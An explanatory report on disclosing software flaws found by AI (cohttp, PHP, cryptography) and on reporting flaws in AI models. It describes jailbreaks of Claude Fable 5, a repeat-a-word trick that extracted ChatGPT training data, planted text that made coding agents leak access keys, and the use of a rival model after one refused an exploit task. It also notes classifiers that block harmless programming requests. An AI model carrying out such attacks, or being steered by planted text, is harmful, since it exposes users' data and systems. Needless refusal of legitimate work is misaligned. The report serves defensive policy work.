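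Funding could add the people the process lacks, but most of Glasswing's support has come as usage credits. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, while the news aggregator Particle News puts Anthropic's contribution to open-source security at $4 million. Credits mainly pay for more searching, which adds to the backlog unless someone also pays for repairs. Divided equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November, $4 million would come to about $5,900 each, enough for a few weeks of a programmer's time. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription, which may help them test and review patches.

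Ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them could save the most work, because attackers exploit so few. Severity ratings are a poor substitute because they measure how much damage an attack could do, not how likely it is. They can also be inflated, which makes it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

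The industry body FIRST runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. It helps organisations decide which updates to install first. It is less useful to maintainers with unpublished reports, because it scores only flaws that have a public CVE entry. Its estimates also depend on attackers' past behaviour, and attackers may ignore fewer flaws once AI makes it easy to write an attack for each one.

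Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts maintainers' deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Maintainers of projects with overdue serious flaws get 30 more days before Anthropic publishes the reports. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the flaw secret protects users for less time. Its ledger offers some support for this, since by September it included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

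The shorter deadline may move a serious flaw up a maintainer's list, but it doesn't give the maintainer more time to fix it. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the overdue flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long. Anthropic will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to them. Since 63% of the reports sent by November had no outside review, the new rule may cover only a minority of future reports.

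## Who learns of a software flaw before it is fixed

An embargo protects users only while attackers neither know of the flaw nor can work it out. Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 because it thinks this period is getting shorter. Three episodes in the second half of 2026 tested that view, involving a small web library, the programming language behind most websites, and the cryptography that protects the internet. Each time, someone had to decide whom to tell before users were safe. Waiting leaves users exposed to a flaw they don't know about. Early notice gives defenders time to prepare, but everyone who hears of the flaw can leak it.

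### Ten minutes at cohttp

Anil Madhavapeddy, a professor of computer science at Cambridge, maintains cohttp, an open-source library that lets programs in the OCaml language communicate over the web. In August, someone told him privately on a Slack channel that an AI model had found a flaw in it, according to *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026). Madhavapeddy writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026) that he would normally have fixed the flaw privately, informed affected users and then published an advisory. This time he put the proposed fix in the project's public code repository so that more people could check it. About ten minutes later, his web server began receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw.

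Madhavapeddy released the corrected version on 22 August. Cornelißen found that the proposed fix had been public since 14 August, so for eight days attackers could study it while users had no new release to install. (Cornelißen gives the release date as 28 August, but Madhavapeddy announced the release in a post of 22 August.)

The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they seem, because automated scanners test web servers for common kinds of flaw all day and some of these requests might have come anyway. Madhavapeddy inferred from the match that automated programs were watching public repositories, which is plausible, but he had evidence from only one server and one event.

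Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. Before publishing the fix, he asked an AI agent to look at roughly the right part of the code, without describing the flaw or giving a line number. In under a minute, the agent found several related problems and built a working attack against a server on his own machine. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI security, notes that Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro after Claude Fable refused the task. One company's safeguards therefore offer little protection when a rival's model will do the same work.

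Madhavapeddy argues that an embargo hides the details of a flaw, which attackers used to need. Working backwards from a fix to an attack took skill and often days. If an AI agent can turn a vague hint into an attack in a minute, the hint is almost as useful as the details. Open-source maintainers can hardly avoid giving hints, because they discuss and test changes in public.

A hint about a flaw helps attackers more when there is less code to search. Project Zero's early notices name the supplier and the product but give no technical details, so they help attackers very little when the product is a phone's operating system. For a single small library, such a notice might be enough for attackers to find the flaw, particularly if it also identified the type of flaw.

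Madhavapeddy published the fix before the release was ready. This let more people check it, but it also gave attackers more to work from when most users had not heard of the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wants projects to write and release fixes faster, which would shorten users' exposure whether or not a fix is made public before its release.

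Official notices are also taking longer to appear. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, and relies on the code-hosting site GitHub to assign CVE numbers to its flaws. He said in August that this used to take two or three days and now took three to four weeks, so he was releasing fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". An attacker can read such a fix immediately, while a company that tracks flaws by CVE number may not notice it for a month.

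### How the PHP embargo failed

More than 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP, by some estimates. In August 2026 two security companies independently found critical flaws in it that let an attacker run programs on someone else's web server. Wiz found two, using its own tool together with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Calif found one of the same two with GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for securing open-source software.

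The dates below come from Wiz and from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language. Willison quotes both accounts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz reports the flaws to PHP's security team |
| 21 September | PHP's team acknowledges the reports and begins a coordinated fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE numbers start to circulate on forums and social media |
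| 20 October, 19:30 UTC | PHP's team announces the coming release early, and moves it forward by a day |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | New time for the release of the fix |

The flaw stayed secret for eight weeks after Wiz reported it, then leaked on the last day before the fix. The first leak contained no technical details and got the release time and severity score wrong. Calif's video revealed slightly more. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the PHP Foundation believes they helped others build attacks sooner. Some of those attacks were circulating before the fix was released.

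In *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, Krazit (2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation that broke down at the decisive moment. He also reports that many site owners took their sites offline while they waited for the fix, which they could do only because PHP's team had warned them about 18 hours ahead. The warning also alerted attackers that something serious was coming, but the CVE numbers had already leaked by then, so withholding the warning would not have protected anyone.

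PHP's team took four weeks to acknowledge Wiz's reports, while CISA recommends two or three business days. That delay may have been the greater danger, because two companies had found the same flaw in the same month, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, and a criminal group with a similar model could have found it too. Wiz's dates may overstate the delay, since OpenAI describes two months of joint work on the flaws, which would have begun in August.

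In *PHP2Shell*, Katie Moussouris (2026), who runs the consultancy Luta Security, compares the episode with the disclosure of a flaw that Dan Kaminsky discovered in 2008 in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. In both cases, a security company accidentally published the details. But the main DNS suppliers had released patches about two weeks before the mistake, whereas PHP's users had no patch to install when Calif's video appeared. Moussouris expects many more disclosures that involve many organisations, because people with AI tools are now searching the same basic software.

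### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On 21 October, the day of the PHP release, OpenAI used the experience to propose a general procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes its five stages.

1. Confirm and fix. The maintainers, the researchers who found the flaw and their technical partners check that it is real, work out how much damage it could do, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
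2. Give affected organisations a head start. A distributor may have to adapt the fix to an older version of the software. A hosting company may want to test a temporary defence, and a security company may write filters that block malicious traffic before it reaches a website.
3. Bring in governments. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners went to CISA, the National Cyber Director's office, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and some partners abroad.
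4. Widen the circle. Once the fix and the plan for disclosing it are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. Publish and help. After the maintainers release the patch, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps operators to install it.

The maintainers have the final say on who learns of a flaw early. The plan gives them three criteria: an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. They should apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. Each participant gets only the information its work requires, which may be the traces an attack would leave in network logs or a complete working attack. OpenAI warns, much as Madhavapeddy does, that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

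The participants reconsider the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, news of it leaks, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs are putting users at greater risk. For example, PHP's team moved the release forward on 20 October.

The maintainers are formally in charge, but they may find it hard to overrule a company that supplies the models, the engineers and the contacts in government. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post, OpenAI leads the coalition and PHP's maintainers lead "the fixes and release". That division of labour is reasonable, but whoever leads the coalition will have considerable influence over its membership. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (August 2026) describes a simpler situation. It tells maintainers of PHP projects that a private report is "a head start", that they have time to check it, and that they decide what to do next.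 This is good advice for a project with one report from one researcher, but it is harder to follow when two security companies, an AI developer and several governments already know about the flaw.

The plan also would not have prevented Calif's mistake. Rules about who gets which details apply to organisations that receive information from the group, but Calif had found one of the flaws itself and already had a working attack. The early announcement seems to have led Calif to publish too soon. A firmer rule would bar anyone from publishing anything until the maintainers confirm that users can download the fix.

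Another difficulty is that the second stage benefits some people more than others. There is a strong reason to tell a large hosting company early, because it can protect all its customers weeks before the public hears of a flaw, and many of them would never have installed a patch themselves. But someone who runs a website on their own server learns of the flaw at the fifth stage, along with the attackers, and security companies with early access gain a selling point over competitors without it.

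OpenAI left the most disputed matter open and asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long flaws should stay secret, how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and how to fix old versions that no longer get updates. It also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a vulnerability to repair systems that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. In the longer term, it imagines constant scanning of the whole internet, which would either alert a site's owner or patch the system directly. Direct patching could end the long wait for people to install updates, but somebody other than the owner would be changing live systems, and a faulty repair could take many of them down at once.

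### Trust or speed

OpenAI expects serious findings like the PHP flaws to "increase sharply in the coming months", so it will have to rely on its procedure often. Some security specialists want to keep such procedures and make people follow them, while others want less information kept secret.

Emily Fox of Red Hat, which distributes open-source software to businesses, is in the first group. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that disclosure still needs a process that depends on people and trust, however fast AI finds flaws and builds attacks. The PHP case gives her some support. When the CVE numbers leaked, PHP's team had to judge whether to release the fix immediately, keep to the schedule or choose a time in between. If the rule had been to release immediately after any leak, a stranger could have used a rumour to force the team to release a fix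 before testing was finished.

Another embargo failed in November, when a company published a blog post about a serious flaw roughly six hours early, before the supplier had released its patch. Semgrep, where the security specialist who writes as Space Rogue works, had received about a day's notice of the flaw and had prepared protections for its customers. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, Space Rogue (2026) concedes that suppliers are slow to act and that coordination is messy. But he regards an embargo as an agreement among people trying to fix a problem before criminals can exploit it, and thinks some companies break it for publicity. Companies like Red Hat and Semgrep have an interest in early notice because they can use it to serve their customers, though the customers benefit as well.

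The more organisations know of a flaw, the harder it is to trust that none will leak it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 10 organisations, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why OpenAI's plan leaves the widest private notice until the fourth stage, when the fix is ready and a leak does less harm.

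Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, argues that many flaws don't need embargoes. He praises a policy that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program, adopted in October. People who find low- or medium-severity flaws in curl now report them in the public issue tracker, where the maintainers treat them as ordinary bugs. This saves overworked maintainers the effort of keeping minor flaws secret. By VulnCheck's count, the confirmed flaws in Anthropic's reports to curl were all low-severity, so none would need an embargo under the new policy.

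The person reporting a flaw may misjudge its severity. Claude rated far more flaws as high or critical than maintainers did. Overrating severity only keeps too many reports private, but underrating it would make a dangerous flaw public before anyone had started to fix it.

Continuous release goes further by having maintainers publish each fix as soon as it is ready, instead of saving it for a scheduled version. The flaw then has to stay secret only while it is being repaired. This suits a web service or a browser, which the supplier can update without asking anyone. It suits a library like cohttp less well because cohttp's fixes, like curl's, reach most users only through other people's products.

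It also conflicts with another piece of security advice. Attackers sometimes take over an open-source project and release a version containing malicious code. In September Willison suggested that the best defence was probably for programmers to wait a few days before installing any new release, so that somebody else might notice the problem first. But programmers who wait remain exposed in the meantime to every flaw the release fixes. Exempting security fixes from the wait would help, but an attacker could label a malicious release as a security fix.

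Embargoes still make sense for serious flaws in software that many organisations have to adapt, provided the embargoes are short and everyone knows what will end them. PHP is the clearest case, because hosting and security companies could protect millions of sites that would otherwise have had to wait until their owners updated them. Embargoes are much less useful for minor flaws, or when suppliers can update every copy themselves.

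### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that some of the internet's cryptography is weaker than experts had believed. Each company had discovered this independently while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics, so no patch can fix them, and every product that uses the affected methods has had them from the start, even if it was programmed correctly.

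The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. They propose moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The newer standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the findings do not affect them.

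Under OpenAI's plan for software, maintainers learn of a flaw first and governments third. In this case the order was reversed, partly because a mathematical method has no maintainer who can issue a fix. The organisations that would need early warning include nearly every bank, phone maker and government, which is too many to keep the flaw secret.

The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, in two American notices that seemed to disagree. The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, in its own notice, wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the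 two. They are probably compatible, because a risk to state secrets over several years can be serious without being an emergency for everyone else. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a longer passage, in which the significant threat is the new discovery together with "the existing concerns about quantum computing".

The NSA told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. It said they should list where they use public-key algorithms, which let two computers communicate securely without sharing a secret beforehand, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems have to use quantum-resistant algorithms, a deadline the NSA had set before the announcement.

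Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for urgent action, but kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for organisations to move their highest-priority systems. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that the discovery was new and valid, that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it, and that people generally need not worry about their bank accounts. Whitehouse wanted organisations to stop treating the 2030 date as optional. He added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that devices that update automatically will get it without their owners doing anything.

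### The cost of saying so little

Withholding the details makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discovery, but how much harder is uncertain. The announcement is itself a hint, because every well-equipped laboratory now knows that the weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them. This hint is much vaguer than the one Madhavapeddy gave his agent, and the problem is far more difficult. But two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

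The silence also misled people who were trying to follow the advice. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. When the NSA issued its warning two days later without explanation, Otto linked it to that research. Whitehouse distinguished between the two on 3 December, and the companies confirmed on 5 December that they were unrelated. Until then, a cautious security manager could have concluded that the new standards were the broken ones and delayed the move that the NSA was recommending.

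Even now, an organisation cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Bitcoin owners, for example, authorise payments with a method based on elliptic curves, and The Rupture Brief notes that the companies have not revealed whether that method is affected. A bank with thousands of systems faces the same uncertainty. It can start with its most sensitive data, but it will spend some of its effort replacing sound algorithms.

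The new standards are also open to doubt. Anthropic said its November research posed no practical danger, but left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells products for managing cryptography, therefore advises organisations to prepare to replace any algorithm without disrupting their business. Keyfactor could profit from this advice, but it is right, because a company that spends years moving to one new standard may have to move again.

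### Years instead of weeks

A weak method can stay in use long after its weakness is known, as happened with SHA-1. SHA-1 computes a short fingerprint of a file, which lets a computer check that nobody has altered the file. In 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun showed that finding two files with the same fingerprint was much easier than it should have been. A stronger replacement, SHA-2, already existed, but the main web browsers went on accepting website certificates based on SHA-1 until 2017, 12 years after the warning. That same year, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first pair of files with the same fingerprint. In 2022 NIST, the US standards agency, set the end of 2030 as the deadline for phasing SHA-1 out completely, 25 years after the warning.

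The current plans are faster. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected. Google is aiming for 2029. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. But even the two companies that know exactly what is wrong will need up to seven months. A fixed deadline of the kind used for software would expose the details long before most organisations could act, since a 30-day embargo that began on 5 December would end in early January.

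*NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, presumably to read them once they can break the encryption. Patching a web server stops future attacks, but adopting a new algorithm doesn't protect messages already recorded, so it is already too late for some data. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Buyers needed to know this before signing contracts, and each month of secrecy meant more such purchases.

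### Whether governments should hear first

Telling a government early about a weakness like this lets it test the claim, warn allies through classified channels, protect its most sensitive networks and set deadlines that private companies cannot impose. Britain's agency knew enough to reassure the public within a day of the American notices, which would have been difficult if it had learned of the discovery from the press.

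A government that learns of a software flaw first may delay disclosing it for its own reasons, since governments also break into computers. The NSA protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption is both useful and dangerous to it. By most accounts, the agency once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own operations. Such secrets can also be stolen. In 2017 somebody leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other hackers built it into WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

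The choice of which governments to tell also matters. Anthropic and OpenAI mention telling only the United States, which then told Britain. Other countries use much of the same cryptography and may have learned of the weaknesses from the public warning on 2 December. The Rupture Brief objects that two AI companies and the officials they consult are gaining private knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. The companies reply that testing models before release for the ability to find such weaknesses gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

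That is a good defence of doing the research and withholding the methods, but a weaker one of an embargo with no end. Suppliers notified by Project Zero know when their 90 days end, and OpenAI's own plan lists the events that would change the timetable. For the cryptographic weaknesses, the companies' statement gives neither a date nor a condition for naming the affected algorithms. The companies could keep the methods secret and still commit to naming the algorithms by a fixed date, or earlier if someone else finds the weaknesses or starts to exploit them.

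## Reporting flaws in AI models

Software disclosure works on the assumption that somebody can repair the flaw and that users can install the repair. Neither is certain when the flaw lies in how an AI model behaves. A model flaw is a repeatable unwanted behaviour, whether or not it is a security problem. Examples include a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a model that explains how to grow a pathogen when the request is worded a certain way. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge that reporting for such flaws is "decades behind" reporting for software flaws.

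### Why model flaws are harder to fix

A programmer who finds a vulnerability in an ordinary program can usually point to the lines that cause it and correct them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and there may be no single one to correct. The same request may also produce a harmful answer once and a refusal the next time, so a useful report gives a rate, such as 12 harmful answers in 200 attempts. Checking a repair takes statistics too, because a tester who sees no harmful answers in 300 attempts still can't rule out a true rate of almost 1%.

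Anthropic had to make such a repair in June 2026. The safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5, include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related, restricted model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

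According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, a drawback that software patches seldom have. Developers can also retrain the model itself, but this too may only make the behaviour rarer, and it can unintentionally change other behaviours.

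A flaw in one company's AI model often affects other companies' models too, because developers train similar models on similar data. In software, this happens mainly when products share code, and the supplier of that code can write one fix for all of them. AI developers whose models have the same flaw each have to find their own fix.

### The ChatGPT disclosure of 2023

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that ChatGPT could start producing pieces of its training data, including people's phone numbers and email addresses, when told to repeat a word over and over. They told OpenAI privately and published after the customary 90 days. OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a reprint of a WIRED article, states that the team worked with OpenAI to fix the flaw before publication. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT was answering requests to repeat a word forever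 with a warning that the request might break OpenAI's rules.

Blocking the request stops that trick, but the model has still memorised the data, and a different request might extract it. The disclosure itself went well. The team included experienced security researchers, who borrowed a convention from software because AI had none.

### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, 34 authors proposed such a convention in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They included some of the people who had found the ChatGPT flaw, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Two of the 34, Longpre and Appel (2025), explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many outside researchers never report what they find, or tell only one developer. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre complains that flaws either disappear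 into a developer's inbox or end up on social media as public shaming, and that neither ensures a fix.

The proposal begins with a standard report. Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a painkiller when people write in Welsh. The report would identify the system, give the time of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the company policy the answers violate. It would also state how often relevant prompts produced the bad advice, and include tags to help the developer decide how urgent the problem is.

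The researcher would send the report to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to everyone who might have to act. These could include the chatbot's developer, rival developers, the makers of health apps built on the model, the sites that host it and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

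The group also wants each developer to run a reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports and lets researchers track the repair, so an email address alone would not be enough. It wants developers to pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and to protect researchers who follow the rules.

Longpre and several co-authors have since built part of this system. For FLARE-AI, they compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a flaw is already public or about to be, but only two of the forms included that question.

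FLARE-AI's form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, since merely possessing it can be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The software then suggests recipients and produces one report that all their computers can read.

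*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations, so one report does not yet reach every affected developer. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports because one would attract attackers, but without stored reports it can't follow up with a developer who ignores a report or negotiate a deadline. A recipient such as the CERT Coordination Center, which already does this work for software, would have to do it instead.

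### Legal protection for researchers

People who test a model for harmful behaviour often break the developer's terms of use, which may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. The developer could then sue them or close their accounts. A 2024 paper described by Stanford HAI found that none of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

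The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Longpre and Appel recommend that a company commit to taking no legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its published rules for testing. The 2025 proposal also covers account bans, which matter because a researcher without an account may be unable to continue the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for conditional rather than blanket immunity. Researchers would have to disclose responsibly, not take or misuse sensitive information, and show that they had complied if there were a dispute. The paper points out that companies can offer most of this by contract, without waiting for legislation.

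American law gives researchers partial protection. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, who warns that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a hiring chatbot discriminates is not obviously security research. The policy also covers only criminal charges, so companies can still sue.

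HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, introduced a standard AI safe harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support the researcher if someone else sues. It doesn't protect researchers from companies that haven't adopted it. HackerOne earns money from outside testing, but its interest here is the same as the researchers'.

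In its general disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy covers flaws in the company's information systems, and the terms for people who test the model's behaviour are much stricter.

### What companies reward in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI pay most for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and a private OpenAI programme focus on biological threats. OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme in March for other safety flaws, mainly in agents. The table also draws on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's (2026) *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

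| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Other harmful content |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Jailbreaks for hacking | None | Other subjects |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $50,000 | Other subjects |
| OpenAI, safety (public) | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
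| Google | Attacks that alter accounts, leak data or steal a model | $20,000 | Jailbreaks and alignment problems |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws | Not given | Model behaviour, which goes to an email address |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks. Reporting the Welsh painkiller flaw would probably earn no payment under any of these programmes, although OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

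OpenAI also requires that an attack that hijacks an agent through planted text work at least 50% of the time. This keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 5% of the time would not qualify, yet it would hijack about 50 of every 1,000 agents that read the planted text. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high. It also quotes more detailed rules that let OpenAI accept a less reliable attack if the effect is serious.

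By mid-2026, according to the same post, OpenAI's public safety programme had rewarded only six findings, and the recent average reward was $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Alternatively, few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have judged reports harshly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why.

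### Fixes without public notice

Model flaws mostly fall outside the CVE catalogue. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products but not to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other model behaviour. Anthropic gained the authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own software on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan of the news site Forkast.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that a CVE entry should describe a weakness in a product that breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that the real weakness usually lies in the application around the model. A working group of the CVE programme takes a similar view, according to minutes of the CVE Board. For example, if planted text can make a coding agent reveal passwords, the agent's maker can stop giving it access to them. But the painkiller flaw has no such remedy. Without a shared number,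 two developers may not realise they are working on the same problem, and users can't look up whether their version has it.

Even flaws in applications can go unannounced. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that planted text could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub reveal access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum. None of them published a notice or assigned a CVE number, so people using older versions did not know they were at risk. Anthropic has since assigned a CVE number to a flaw in its coding agent, Claude Code, that researchers presented in August, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

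Other reports get no substantive response. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### The companies' reasons, and the researchers' replies

Google does not think a reward programme suits jailbreaks, because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and instead asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products. OpenAI gives a similar reason for excluding forbidden content from its public programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe the method behind it. They received no confirmation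 that anyone had received the report.

Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in under three weeks, which shows that a company can act quickly on a good report. But the fix was a filter for that one technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

The volume of reports is a more practical worry, because anyone with a chatbot can produce a rude answer and ask for money, and thousands of people may send in the same trick. OpenAI therefore excludes jailbreaks that yield only rude language or easily searchable facts, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* ruled out payment for issues the company already knew about. The maintainers who received Project Glasswing's reports know how much work poorly sorted findings create. Researchers suggest having a language model sort reports first, and publishing the criteria for a serious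 flaw so that people don't send in trivial ones. A shared coordinator could also merge duplicates so that each developer doesn't have to.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale that rates jailbreaks used for hacking from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. They may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

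If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, assessors rate it 0. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June, when it pointed out that every other model it tested, including GPT-5.5, could write the exploit code that Fable 5 had written. That comparison is relevant to how much an attacker gains from Fable 5, but a dangerous behaviour shared by several companies' models is also a reason to coordinate with more developers. If each company rates the flaw lower because its rivals' models have it too, nobody may treat it as urgent.

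The companies' strongest reason for caution is that publishing a jailbreak teaches it to criminals. Both biology programmes bind participants to secrecy, and Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the prompts and the harmful answers should stay secret. But they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers. Under these agreements, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT may not be allowed to tell both companies.

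Anthropic already allows most of this for hacking. Anyone can report a Fable 5 jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Instructions for a biological weapon may need to stay secret for longer than a hacking technique. That would justify withholding the method, but not withholding whether the company fixed the flaw or how long the fix took.

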